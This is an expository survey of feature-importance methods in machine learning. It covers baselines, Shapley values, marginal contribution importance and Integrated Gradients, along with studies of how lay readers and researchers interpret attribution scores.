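# What makes an input feature important to an AI model: definitions, expectations and evidence

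## What would it take to turn "importance" into a formula?

Feature importance is a family of measures of how much each part of a machine learning model's input matters to its output. Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of d values, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. The features might be the columns in a table of loan applicants (income, age, number of open accounts), the pixels in an image, or the words in a text. Most methods give each feature a number, called its attribution score. Others return only a short list of the features that matter most, which researchers call feature selection.

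People want such scores for different reasons. In the university lecture *Feature importance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) mention an engineer who wants to find out why a prediction was wrong, a domain expert who asks how the model reached its conclusion, and a user whose loan request was refused. The user's question is about local importance, which concerns a single prediction. Global importance concerns a whole population of inputs and can be quite different. For example, a rare allergy may determine the prediction for one patient but barely affect a model's accuracy across all of a hospital's patients.

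It also matters whether the person wants to learn about the model or about the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for each combination of global or local importance with the model or the data. An engineer who checks how sensitive a model is to some feature needs global importance to the model, and a customer who was refused credit needs local importance to the model. A scientist who trains a model to find the genes related to a disease has little interest in the model itself and needs global importance in the data. A patient with a CT scan needs local importance in the data, where the important features are the places where the tumour is.

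The engineer and the scientist reach different answers when two features carry the same information. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a dataset that records height in both centimetres and inches. If a model uses only the centimetres, the inches have no importance to the model, although both columns are equally informative in the data.

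One way to clarify what someone means by importance is to ask what would make a feature unimportant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask this and find several incompatible answers. A feature may be unimportant because the model's output never changes when the feature varies, because the feature has no statistical relation to the outcome (with or without the other features taken into account), because the best possible predictions are just as good without it, or because intervening on it does not change the outcome. For example, if a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, knowing whether someone takes it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses their blood pressure reading, but stopping the drug would change their risk.

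### From a model to values for sets of features

Harel and colleagues point out that most definitions that treat the model as a black box have the same two steps. First, a value function v assigns a number v(S) to every set S of features. Then a rule turns those numbers into one score per feature. Covert and Lee give the example of a doctor reading a scan. To find out which regions the diagnosis depends on, one can cover parts of the scan and see whether the diagnosis changes. Here the value function gives the diagnosis for every way of covering the scan, and the rule combines those diagnoses into a score for each region.

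The first difficulty is deciding what the model should output when some features are covered, because a trained model expects all d inputs and usually has no setting for "income unknown". *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found this step in 26 published methods. In that paper, a proper extension of a model to sets of features must agree with the original model when every feature is present, and must not depend on the values of absent features. Blurring part of a photograph fails the second requirement because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones, so a mountain, for example, remains recognizable.

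A second decision is which behaviour of the model v should measure. Using the prediction for one input gives local scores, while using accuracy over the whole dataset gives global scores. In the global case, v(S) is the reduction in average error that the features in S make possible. This kind of value function is normally monotone, meaning that adding a feature to S never lowers v, because a good predictor can ignore extra information. A value function for a single prediction need not be monotone, because another fact about an applicant may raise or lower the predicted risk.

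### Three ways to treat a feature as absent

Let x be the input to explain. The simplest device is a fixed baseline b, a reference input that supplies the missing values:

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere)

The baseline is often all zeros, or black or grey pixels for an image. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows on a linear model that an all-zeros baseline can give odd results, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, if a linear model's output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, a day at 20 °C scores 20 against a baseline of 0 °C. If the same model is rewritten to use Fahrenheit, with a baseline of 0 °F, the same day scores about 37.8. Average values are a common alternative, but a person of exactly average height then gets a height score of zero in a linear model, however heavily the model relies on height.

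Independent sampling replaces the single baseline with many. Draw a random input B from the data, fill the gaps with its values, and average over the draws:

v(S) = average of f(x on S, B elsewhere)

This breaks the link between the features in S and the rest, so the model has to score some combinations that never occur, such as a thin person's waist size with a heavy person's weight.

Conditional sampling keeps the link. It averages only over inputs that are compatible with what is known:

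v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X that agree with x on S

Conditional sampling makes every combination realistic, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people, using age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index still received a score under conditional sampling because it is correlated with features that the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that this could mislead fairness audits by making an unused feature look as if it had influenced the decision. They also found that if each of an applicant's values occurs nowhere else in the dataset, fixing any one of them leaves only that applicant to average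 over, so the Shapley rule (described below) gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes.

Researchers disagree about which kind of sampling is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the unconditional average is correct because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional average as the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues hold that the choice depends on the purpose, and ran a test for each side.

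In the loan test, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent sampling than when it came from conditional sampling. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the score from independent sampling is the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test measures. The gene test is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model on it, and checked which scores recovered the 40. Conditional sampling recovered more of them because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the sparse model had left out. On this evidence, independent sampling suits questions about the model and conditional sampling can suit questions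 about the data, though the gene result comes from one simulated response with a simple additive form.

### Four rules for turning set values into scores

Once v is fixed, we still need a rule to combine its values. All four rules below use marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v from adding i to S.

The first candidate is the value of the feature alone, with ∅ for the empty set:

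alone(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)

Geneticists use this type of score when they test one location in the genome at a time for association with a disease. The rule misses any effect that a feature has only in combination with other features.

Removal starts from the other end, with all the features F present, and takes one away:

removal(i) = v(F) − v(F without i)

Two old and simple methods follow this rule. Occlusion blanks out a region of an image and records how far the prediction for that image drops, so it is local. The permutation test, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much accuracy the model loses overall, so it is global. Removal can give misleading scores when features are duplicated. If a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, a model that can use either column does just as well when one is removed, so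 both score zero.

The Shapley value averages over everything between these extremes. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants, and he derived it from a short list of axioms. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, and note the marginal contribution of i at the moment it arrives. The score is the average over all orders. Written as a sum over the sets S that do not contain i, where s is the number of features in S, it is:

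Shapley(i) = sum over S of s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, and each has weight 1/2.

The fourth rule takes the largest marginal contribution instead of the average:

MCI(i) = maximum over S of (v(S with i) − v(S))

Catav and colleagues named this measure Marginal Contribution Feature Importance and designed it for scientists studying correlated genes. In their example, a target is true when feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 are true, and v measures how much information a set of features carries about the target. The Shapley scores are 0.65 for feature 1 and 0.15 each for features 2 and 3. Adding three exact copies of feature 1 lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the scores of features 2 and 3 to 0.18 each, so the most informative feature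 ranks last. In the same way, a laboratory that measured a suspected biological mechanism through several proteins would lower each protein's score. Marginal Contribution Feature Importance uses each feature's largest contribution, which is 0.75 for feature 1 and 0.25 each for features 2 and 3, with or without the copies.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Testing each feature alone, or removing one feature at a time, takes about one extra evaluation of v per feature. The Shapley value and the largest contribution involve every subset of features, and 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets. Programs therefore estimate both from samples unless the model has a structure that allows a shortcut.

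### One example, four answers

AND, OR and XOR can each be treated as a model with two features that are either 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. In this example, both features are 1 in the input to explain and 0 in the baseline. The two features play identical roles in each model, so they get the same score as each other.

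| Model | v(∅) | v(one feature) | v(both) | Alone | Removal | Shapley | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Under AND, a feature achieves nothing alone, but removing it from the pair destroys the result. Under OR, it achieves the full result alone, and removing it from the pair changes nothing. Neither number is a better estimate of some true importance, because the two measure different things. The value alone measures what a feature does without help, and removal measures how much the output depends on it given everything else. The largest contribution, which is 1 in all three models, measures how much the feature can matter in its most favourable context.

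With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of the "alone" and "removal" columns. AND gives (0 + 1)/2 and OR gives (1 + 0)/2, so the scores are the same and can't be used to tell which model produced the output. The difference can matter a good deal to someone refused a loan. Suppose an output of 1 means refusal, and the two features are a low income and a recent missed payment. Under AND, the applicant can get the loan by fixing either problem, but under OR she has to fix both. In both cases, the Shapley values attribute half the refusal to income and half to the missed payment.

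In XOR, averaging hides both features' effects. Each feature raises the output by 1 when it arrives first and lowers it by 1 when it arrives second, so its Shapley score is 0. Raskutti and colleagues warn in general terms that a feature with a Shapley score of zero may still contribute, even though a feature that never contributes always scores zero. XOR also raises a problem for the largest-contribution rule. Catav and colleagues derived that rule for monotone value functions, but here v falls from 1 to 0 when the second feature joins. Their derivation therefore does not cover this case, although the formula still yields a number.

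These results depend on the baseline. If the fixed zeros are replaced with independent sampling in which all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the Shapley scores become 3/8 for AND, 1/8 for OR and −1/4 for XOR. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains the theorem that scores under independent sampling are the average of the scores for each single baseline. For AND, feature 1 scores 1/2 against the baseline (0, 0), 1 against (0, 1), and 0 against (1, 0) and (1, 1), which already give it its actual value. The average is 3/8. For OR, it scores 1/2 against (0, 0) and 0 against the other three baselines, where the output is already 1, so the average is 1/8.

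The other half of the value function, the behaviour it measures, can change the scores just as much. Catav and colleagues say that the value of a feature alone fails to detect XOR, whereas the table gives that value as 1. They measure how much information features carry about the outcome over a population of inputs. When the four combinations are equally common, one feature of an XOR carries no information, while the two together carry one bit. With that value function, the XOR row becomes 0, 1, 1/2, 1, the same as the AND row.

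Sampling over the four combinations gives AND and OR different scores, but some other models that output arbitrary numbers still get identical scores. This happens because the value function for two features has four entries, one for each subset of the features, and the explanation has only two scores. With 20 features, 20 scores summarize more than a million entries.

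## What do people mean when they call a feature important?

A score's formula determines what it measures, but a reader may have a different idea of importance. Statisticians and psychologists studied people's ideas of importance before anyone needed to explain a machine learning model. More recently, researchers have shown people attribution scores and asked what conclusions they draw.

### Relative importance in statistics

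In 1982 the political scientist Christopher Achen separated three things that researchers may mean when they call one variable in a linear regression more important than another. An invented example shows how they come apart. A linear model predicts a household's monthly electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh) from three variables:

| Variable | Effect of one more | Average | Standard deviation | Effect × average | Effect × standard deviation |
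|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 300 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 15 | 66 |
| Residents | 80 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 200 | 96 |
| Hours of air conditioning | 1.5 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 |

Achen's "theoretical importance" is the effect of changing a variable. The electric car ranks first here, although that depends on the choice to compare one car with one hour of air conditioning. "Level importance" is the effect multiplied by the variable's average, which measures how much the variable contributes to typical consumption. Residents rank first on this measure. "Dispersion importance" concerns the differences between households, and air conditioning ranks first because its use varies so much. A family about to buy an electric car needs to know the theoretical importance, while someone who wonders why two similar houses on the same street have such different bills needs the dispersion importance.

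Authors often leave the reader to guess which sense they intend. William Kruskal and Ruth Majors sampled scientific papers that used the term "relative importance", and reported in 1989 that ranking variables by statistical significance was common. This is yet another sense of importance, because statistical significance measures how strong the evidence is against an effect of zero. A tiny effect can be highly significant if the sample is large enough.

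### Which cause do people pick out?

Psychologists study a related judgment called causal selection. A forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people explaining the fire mention the spark and leave out the oxygen.

In influential experiments published in 2017, Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe asked participants to read short stories in which two people's actions lead to an outcome, and then rate how far each action caused it. The researchers varied whether one person broke a rule by acting, and whether the outcome needed both actions or only one. Breaking a rule raised an action's rating when the outcome needed both actions, but lowered it when either action was enough.

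Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas proposed in 2023 that one mental process explains both patterns. In their theory, people imagine other ways things could have gone, mostly ways that are likely and close to what happened. The more strongly a factor correlates with the outcome across those imagined cases, the more people see it as the cause. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed earlier data and ran new experiments with games of chance, and found that this theory fitted people's ratings better than its rivals did.

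The two kinds of story have the same structure as the AND and OR models of the previous section, so we can compare people's judgments with Shapley values. Suppose one factor is present in 10% of cases and another, independently, in 90%, and both are present now. Rarity stands in for rule-breaking here, since psychologists treat both as forms of abnormality. The table gives the Shapley values under independent sampling and each factor's correlation with the outcome over all cases. The correlation is a simplified version of Quillien and Lucas's measure, because it ignores how close each case is to what actually happened.

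| Model | Shapley, rare factor | Shapley, common factor | Correlation, rare factor | Correlation, common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| OR | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Under AND, people, the correlation and the Shapley values all favour the rare factor. Under OR, people and the correlation favour the common factor, while the Shapley values split the credit equally. The split must be equal because either factor alone guarantees the outcome, so the value function treats the two alike. In this case, people do not seem to follow the requirement that interchangeable features get equal scores. The evidence is indirect, since the participants were judging causes in stories and games rather than reading explanations of a model.

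### What lay readers do with a score

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, put explanations of a model in front of nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. The model was a small neural network that used six features to score applications for a higher credit limit. The participants read about an applicant called Alex, who had received a score of 31, and saw three explanations of that result, one at a time:

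- a chart of attribution scores from SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values;
- a counterfactual explanation, which lists the smallest changes to Alex's data that would lead to a different outcome;
- individual conditional expectation curves, which show how Alex's prediction would move if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had the biggest impact, whether the current value of a given feature had contributed positively or negatively, whether increasing that value would raise or lower the prediction, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. The attribution scores are enough to answer only the first two questions.

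All nine participants read those two answers off the chart as intended. Four also thought the sign and size of a score showed how the prediction would change if the feature changed, and three used the signs to decide what Alex should do. Five participants made at least one of these two inferences. One of them, considering three features with negative scores, reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

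A linear model is enough to show the gap in this reasoning. A negative score may mean that the applicant has too little of something that helps, such as years of credit history, or too much of something that hurts, such as debt. Raising the value helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second, and the sign is the same in both. (In other models the scores may not reveal the direction of change at all, as a later section proves.)

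Participants also made the opposite inference, from change to importance. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. Seven treated the features in the smallest set of changes as the most important for the original decision. These participants seem to have had a single idea, that an important feature is one that would change the result. This idea is closest to theoretical importance among Achen's three senses.

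When reading the curves, all nine participants also assumed that what held for Alex would hold for other applicants. They all estimated the combined effect of changing several features by adding up the effects shown in the separate curves. Xuan and colleagues count adding the effects as a correct use of the curves, but it is valid only if the features do not interact, which is not guaranteed in a neural network.

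Showing more explanations did little to correct the misreadings. When the participants saw all three together, they tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One participant, who saw a global ranking that differed from Alex's local ranking, called the difference "very confusing". Xuan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Michael Chromik and others in which users took local scores as a guide to the model's general behaviour.

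Nine interviews can show that people make an inference but give little evidence of how common it is, so Xuan and colleagues ran an online study with 316 participants. Half saw attribution scores and half saw the curves. Everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants, and every question offered the reply "cannot tell from this explanation". That reply was correct for six of the ten. For the attribution scores, those six were about the direction of change, what the applicant could do, and whether the same feature mattered for everyone.

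The 54 people who saw only the scores and a short note got 67.6% of the answerable questions right and recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Two other groups had first asked a chatbot about other applicants. The group whose chatbot explained what the scores could not show recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the group whose chatbot also gave an explanation suited to the question recognised 65.7%. Questions that went beyond the scores were most often about what the applicant could change.

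This evidence suggests that most readers think attribution scores answer more questions than they do. The 28.7% figure is weaker evidence of what they think the answers are, because it pools three kinds of question and counts a participant who guessed "higher" the same as one who firmly believed it. It does not show that 71.3% of people read a negative score as advice to raise the feature. The evidence for that specific reading comes from the handful of interviews.

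### Coloured words

Explanations of language models often show scores as a heat map, with darker colours behind higher-scoring words. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes two assumptions behind this practice. Researchers often interpret the scores causally, expecting that changing a high-scoring word will affect the model more than changing a low-scoring one. They also assume that readers perceive the scores as shown. The paper's experiments tested the second assumption.

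In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from English reviews and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to a model that classified sentiment. The researchers coloured the words at random, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. Any tendency to rate long words differently therefore had to come from the readers.

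Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, fell for words in longer sentences, and gradually increased during the experiment. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning were rated higher than their colour warranted, which suggests that participants confused what the model had used with what they would have used themselves. One participant gave a full stop a 3, despite its red colour, because it was unclear why punctuation would matter.

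Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who read sentences for a fact-checking model, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and order. This time, capital letters also raised ratings. A third experiment, with 60 people, replaced the random colours with scores from a real method, Integrated Gradients, which the next section explains. Apart from the colour itself, only word length had a significant effect in all three experiments. This is probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area behind it. The effect disappeared when the researchers showed the scores as bars, which supports this explanation.

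How important a word looks also depends on the words next to it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and 100 participants, 64 of whom saw random scores and 36 SHAP values. With random scores, a word looked less important next to an unrelated word with a darker colour. The effect could reverse if the word on its left belonged to the same phrase, so a dark "New" could make "York" look more important in "New York".

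In the experiment with SHAP values, Jacovi and colleagues found both kinds of influence again, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right. The exact pattern is therefore less certain than the fact that neighbouring words have an influence. The influence within phrases fits the idea that people regard "New York" as one thing with one importance, whereas the method scores "New" and "York" separately.

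Both studies show that a reader may misjudge how high a score is before drawing any conclusion from it. The credit interviews concern the later step of drawing that conclusion. A better display can prevent some of the misjudgments, but a reader who sees every score as intended may still draw the wrong conclusion.

### What researchers conclude from scores

Expert readers draw some of the same conclusions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs near one input and uses the coefficients as scores. Human coders and a language model classified the claims in each paper, and the team then resolved disagreements between them.

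Of the papers, 97.8% drew conclusions about strength, meaning which features matter more. With SHAP, authors usually measure strength by averaging the absolute values of a feature's scores over the whole dataset. For a linear model with independent sampling, this average is large when a feature has a large coefficient, varies widely, or both, so it is a form of Achen's dispersion importance. In the electricity example, it would rank the electric car last because so few households have one, even though buying one would raise a household's consumption more than a new resident would. A reader who uses this ranking to predict the effect of a change is confusing two senses of importance.

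Of the papers, 75.4% also drew conclusions about direction. The lay readers in the credit interviews relied on the sign of one person's score, but researchers usually plot the scores of many people and check whether high values of the feature go with high scores. In a linear model with independent sampling, this comparison gives the right answer about the model. A single negative score can come from a helpful feature with a low value or a harmful feature with a high value, and the comparison distinguishes the two. The 75.4% therefore measures how often researchers expect scores to reveal a direction, not how often they are wrong.

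Wang and colleagues also object to treating the scores as evidence about the real outcome and not just about the model's predictions, which they found in 42.5% of the papers. One paper took the scores to show which smartphone features customers prefer, and another took them to show what makes hotel guests satisfied. The practice was much rarer in leading journals, at 16.1% of 56 papers, which implies a rate of about 54% among the other 125. These figures come from one field, but they cover conclusions that researchers drew in their own work, had time to consider and had to defend to reviewers.

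### What the law asks for

Laws that give people a right to reasons also differ in what they treat as important. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. To choose the reasons, a lender with a scoring system may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These are two different baselines, in the previous section's terms, and they may pick out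 different factors. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) came closer to asking how changes in the data would affect the result in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must enable the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result, and held that handing over an algorithm is not enough. Attribution scores could help a lender choose its reasons, but they do not by themselves supply the information about variation that the European court described.

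### The expectations

The list below gives what people expect of an important feature or its score. "Documented" means at least one of the studies above found people who drew the inference. "Assumed" means researchers build the expectation into their definitions or tests, or assume that readers share it, but these studies give no evidence that readers do.

- A feature that the model does not use gets a score of zero. Assumed.
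- Interchangeable features get equal scores. Assumed, and the experiments on causal selection count against it when either of two factors is enough for the outcome.
- The scores account for the total, so that nothing in the prediction is left over. Assumed.
- A score shows how much the output would change if the feature changed, and in which direction. Documented in four of the nine credit interviews. Most of the business papers also drew conclusions about direction, usually by comparing many scores.
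- Scores carry over from one case to another. Documented in part: all nine interviewees extended one applicant's curves to other applicants, and Chromik's study found people generalizing from local scores.
- Scores agree for similar inputs, and for different models that predict equally well. Assumed.
- A feature that is important to the model is related to the real outcome. Documented in 42.5% of the business papers.
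- Deleting a feature shows the effect of its absence. Assumed.
- More evidence in favour of a prediction never weakens it. Assumed.
- The effects of several features add up. Documented in all nine interviews, but for readers of curves and not of attribution scores.

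## Which rules single out Shapley values and Integrated Gradients?

Three of the expectations listed above are nearly the same as axioms that Lloyd Shapley used in 1953: an unused feature scores zero, interchangeable features get equal scores, and the scores account for the total. Shapley values are the only way to turn a value function into scores that satisfies these three axioms and a fourth, linearity. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, satisfies similar axioms but can give different scores from Shapley values for the same prediction.

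### Shapley's four axioms

Let F be the set of all d features, and let v be a value function with v(∅) = 0. (If v(∅) is not zero, subtract it from every value.) Write score(i, v) for the score of feature i. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the axioms in essentially this form:

- Completeness: the scores of all the features sum to v(F). For a single prediction, this total is the model's output minus its baseline output.
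- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then score(i, v) = score(j, v). Features that can replace each other in every set get the same score.
- Zero for a feature that never contributes: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then score(i, v) = 0.
- Linearity: score(i, a·v + b·w) = a·score(i, v) + b·score(i, w) for any numbers a and b. For example, if a forecast is the average of two models' outputs, each feature's score for the forecast is the average of its scores for the two models.

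The uniqueness proof uses simple value functions called unanimity games. For a non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game u(T) gives 1 to every set that contains all of T and 0 to every other set, so it is an AND of the features in T. The proof has three steps.

1. Find the scores for c·u(T), where c is any number. A feature outside T never contributes, so it scores 0. The features in T are interchangeable, so they score the same. The scores sum to c, so each feature in T gets c divided by the number of features in T.
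2. Write v as a sum of unanimity games, each with its own coefficient c(T). For a single feature, c({i}) = v({i}). For a pair, the coefficient is the part of the pair's value that the single features leave unexplained: c({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). In general, c(T) is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. This fixes every coefficient, so there is exactly one way to write v as such a sum.
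3. Apply linearity. The score of feature i is the sum of c(T) / |T| over all sets T that contain i, where |T| is the number of features in T.

At most one rule can therefore obey all four axioms, and the average of marginal contributions over all arrival orders does. In any order, the marginal contributions sum to v(F) because each one starts from the value where the previous one ended. Averaging over orders keeps that total. The other three axioms follow directly from the definition.

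In the OR model from the first section, v is 1 for either feature alone and for both together. The coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, so each feature scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For XOR they are 1, 1 and −2, so each feature scores 1 − 2/2 = 0. As step 3 shows, the Shapley value gives each feature its effect alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

### What happens without one of the axioms

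Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is unique only because it obeys all the axioms at once. The invented model f = 6x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃, which ignores a fourth feature, illustrates how other attributions become possible when one axiom is dropped. Every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, so the output rises from 0 to 12.

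| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Marginal contributions in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Zero for a feature that never contributes |
| Equal shares for all features that ever contribute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Linearity |
| Average marginal contribution with every set weighted equally (the Banzhaf value) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Completeness |

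In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and a third axiom, which replaces linearity and the zero axiom. Under this third axiom, if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large under value function v as under value function w, its score must be at least as large under v.

The proof again writes v as a sum of unanimity games. If a game in the sum does not involve feature i, removing that game leaves all of i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i's score stays the same. Repeating this reduces the problem to sums with fewer games, whose scores are already settled. The remaining features, those involved in every game, are interchangeable, so they share the rest of the total equally.

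Symmetry is still necessary. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, adapted Young's axiom under the name "consistency" and claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample with the model x₁x₂x₃. Adding the features in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one added, yet this rule satisfies every axiom Lundberg and Lee list. Sarpong and Commey's survey still omits symmetry when it repeats the claim.

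### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. Such a model has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature when the others stay fixed.

The gradient at the input alone can miss an important feature. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

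IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In practice, a program averages the gradient at between 20 and 300 points on the line. This takes far less computation than estimating Shapley values for an image with 10,000 pixels, where a single arrival order requires 10,000 evaluations of the model.

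Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internals differ. Integrated Gradients satisfies both. It is also linear, gives zero to any feature the function does not depend on, and is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. It satisfies sensitivity because it is complete and gives zero to features that match the baseline, so the one feature that differs must account for the whole difference in output.

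Several methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values in this way. For the model x₁x₂x₃, DeepSHAP assigns the three features scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two features first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first.

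### What its uniqueness needs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, completeness, implementation invariance and the zero axiom. These methods add up the effects of small changes along a route from the baseline to the input. They then claimed that the straight line is the only route that always treats symmetric features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to both claims.

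Part of the trouble came from borrowing theorems about sharing the cost of a joint project. Those theorems assume that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall as a feature rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) fixed the argument with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if a model's output never falls as the features move from their baseline towards their input values, none of the scores can be negative.

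Completeness, linearity, the zero axiom and non-decreasing positivity together allow only weighted averages of path methods whose routes never turn back. Integrated Gradients fits this description, but so does the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Its routes switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value, with one route for each order of the features.

Separating the two methods therefore takes further conditions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that several sets of them are enough. If a method may use only one route that never turns back, symmetry and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units leaves its score the same, provided the baseline is converted too. In the earlier temperature example, the score changed because 0 °F is a different temperature from 0 °C. If a method may average over routes, then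 linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality are together enough.

Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose that two factories emit 5 tonnes and 1 tonne of a pollutant, and the fine is the cube of the total, or 216. Integrated Gradients divides the fine into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the emissions. The Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46, because it averages what each factory adds to the fine when it is counted first and when it is counted last. (The numbers are Sundararajan and Najmi's.) Someone who thinks that every tonne should cost the same would prefer the Integrated Gradients division.

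Integrated Gradients also applies to fewer models than Shapley values do. It doesn't work on tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient. It is even undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ and x₂ are equal all along that line and the function has no gradient where they are equal.

### Two complete answers for one polynomial

A small example shows how the methods come apart. Let f = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the straight line has the form (t, t). The slope for x₁ is x₂² = t², and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t². So:

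IG(1) = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

IG(2) = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

For the Shapley value, v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, and v({1, 2}) is 1. These are the same values as in the earlier AND model, so each feature scores 1/2. Each pair of scores sums to 1, the amount by which the output rises.

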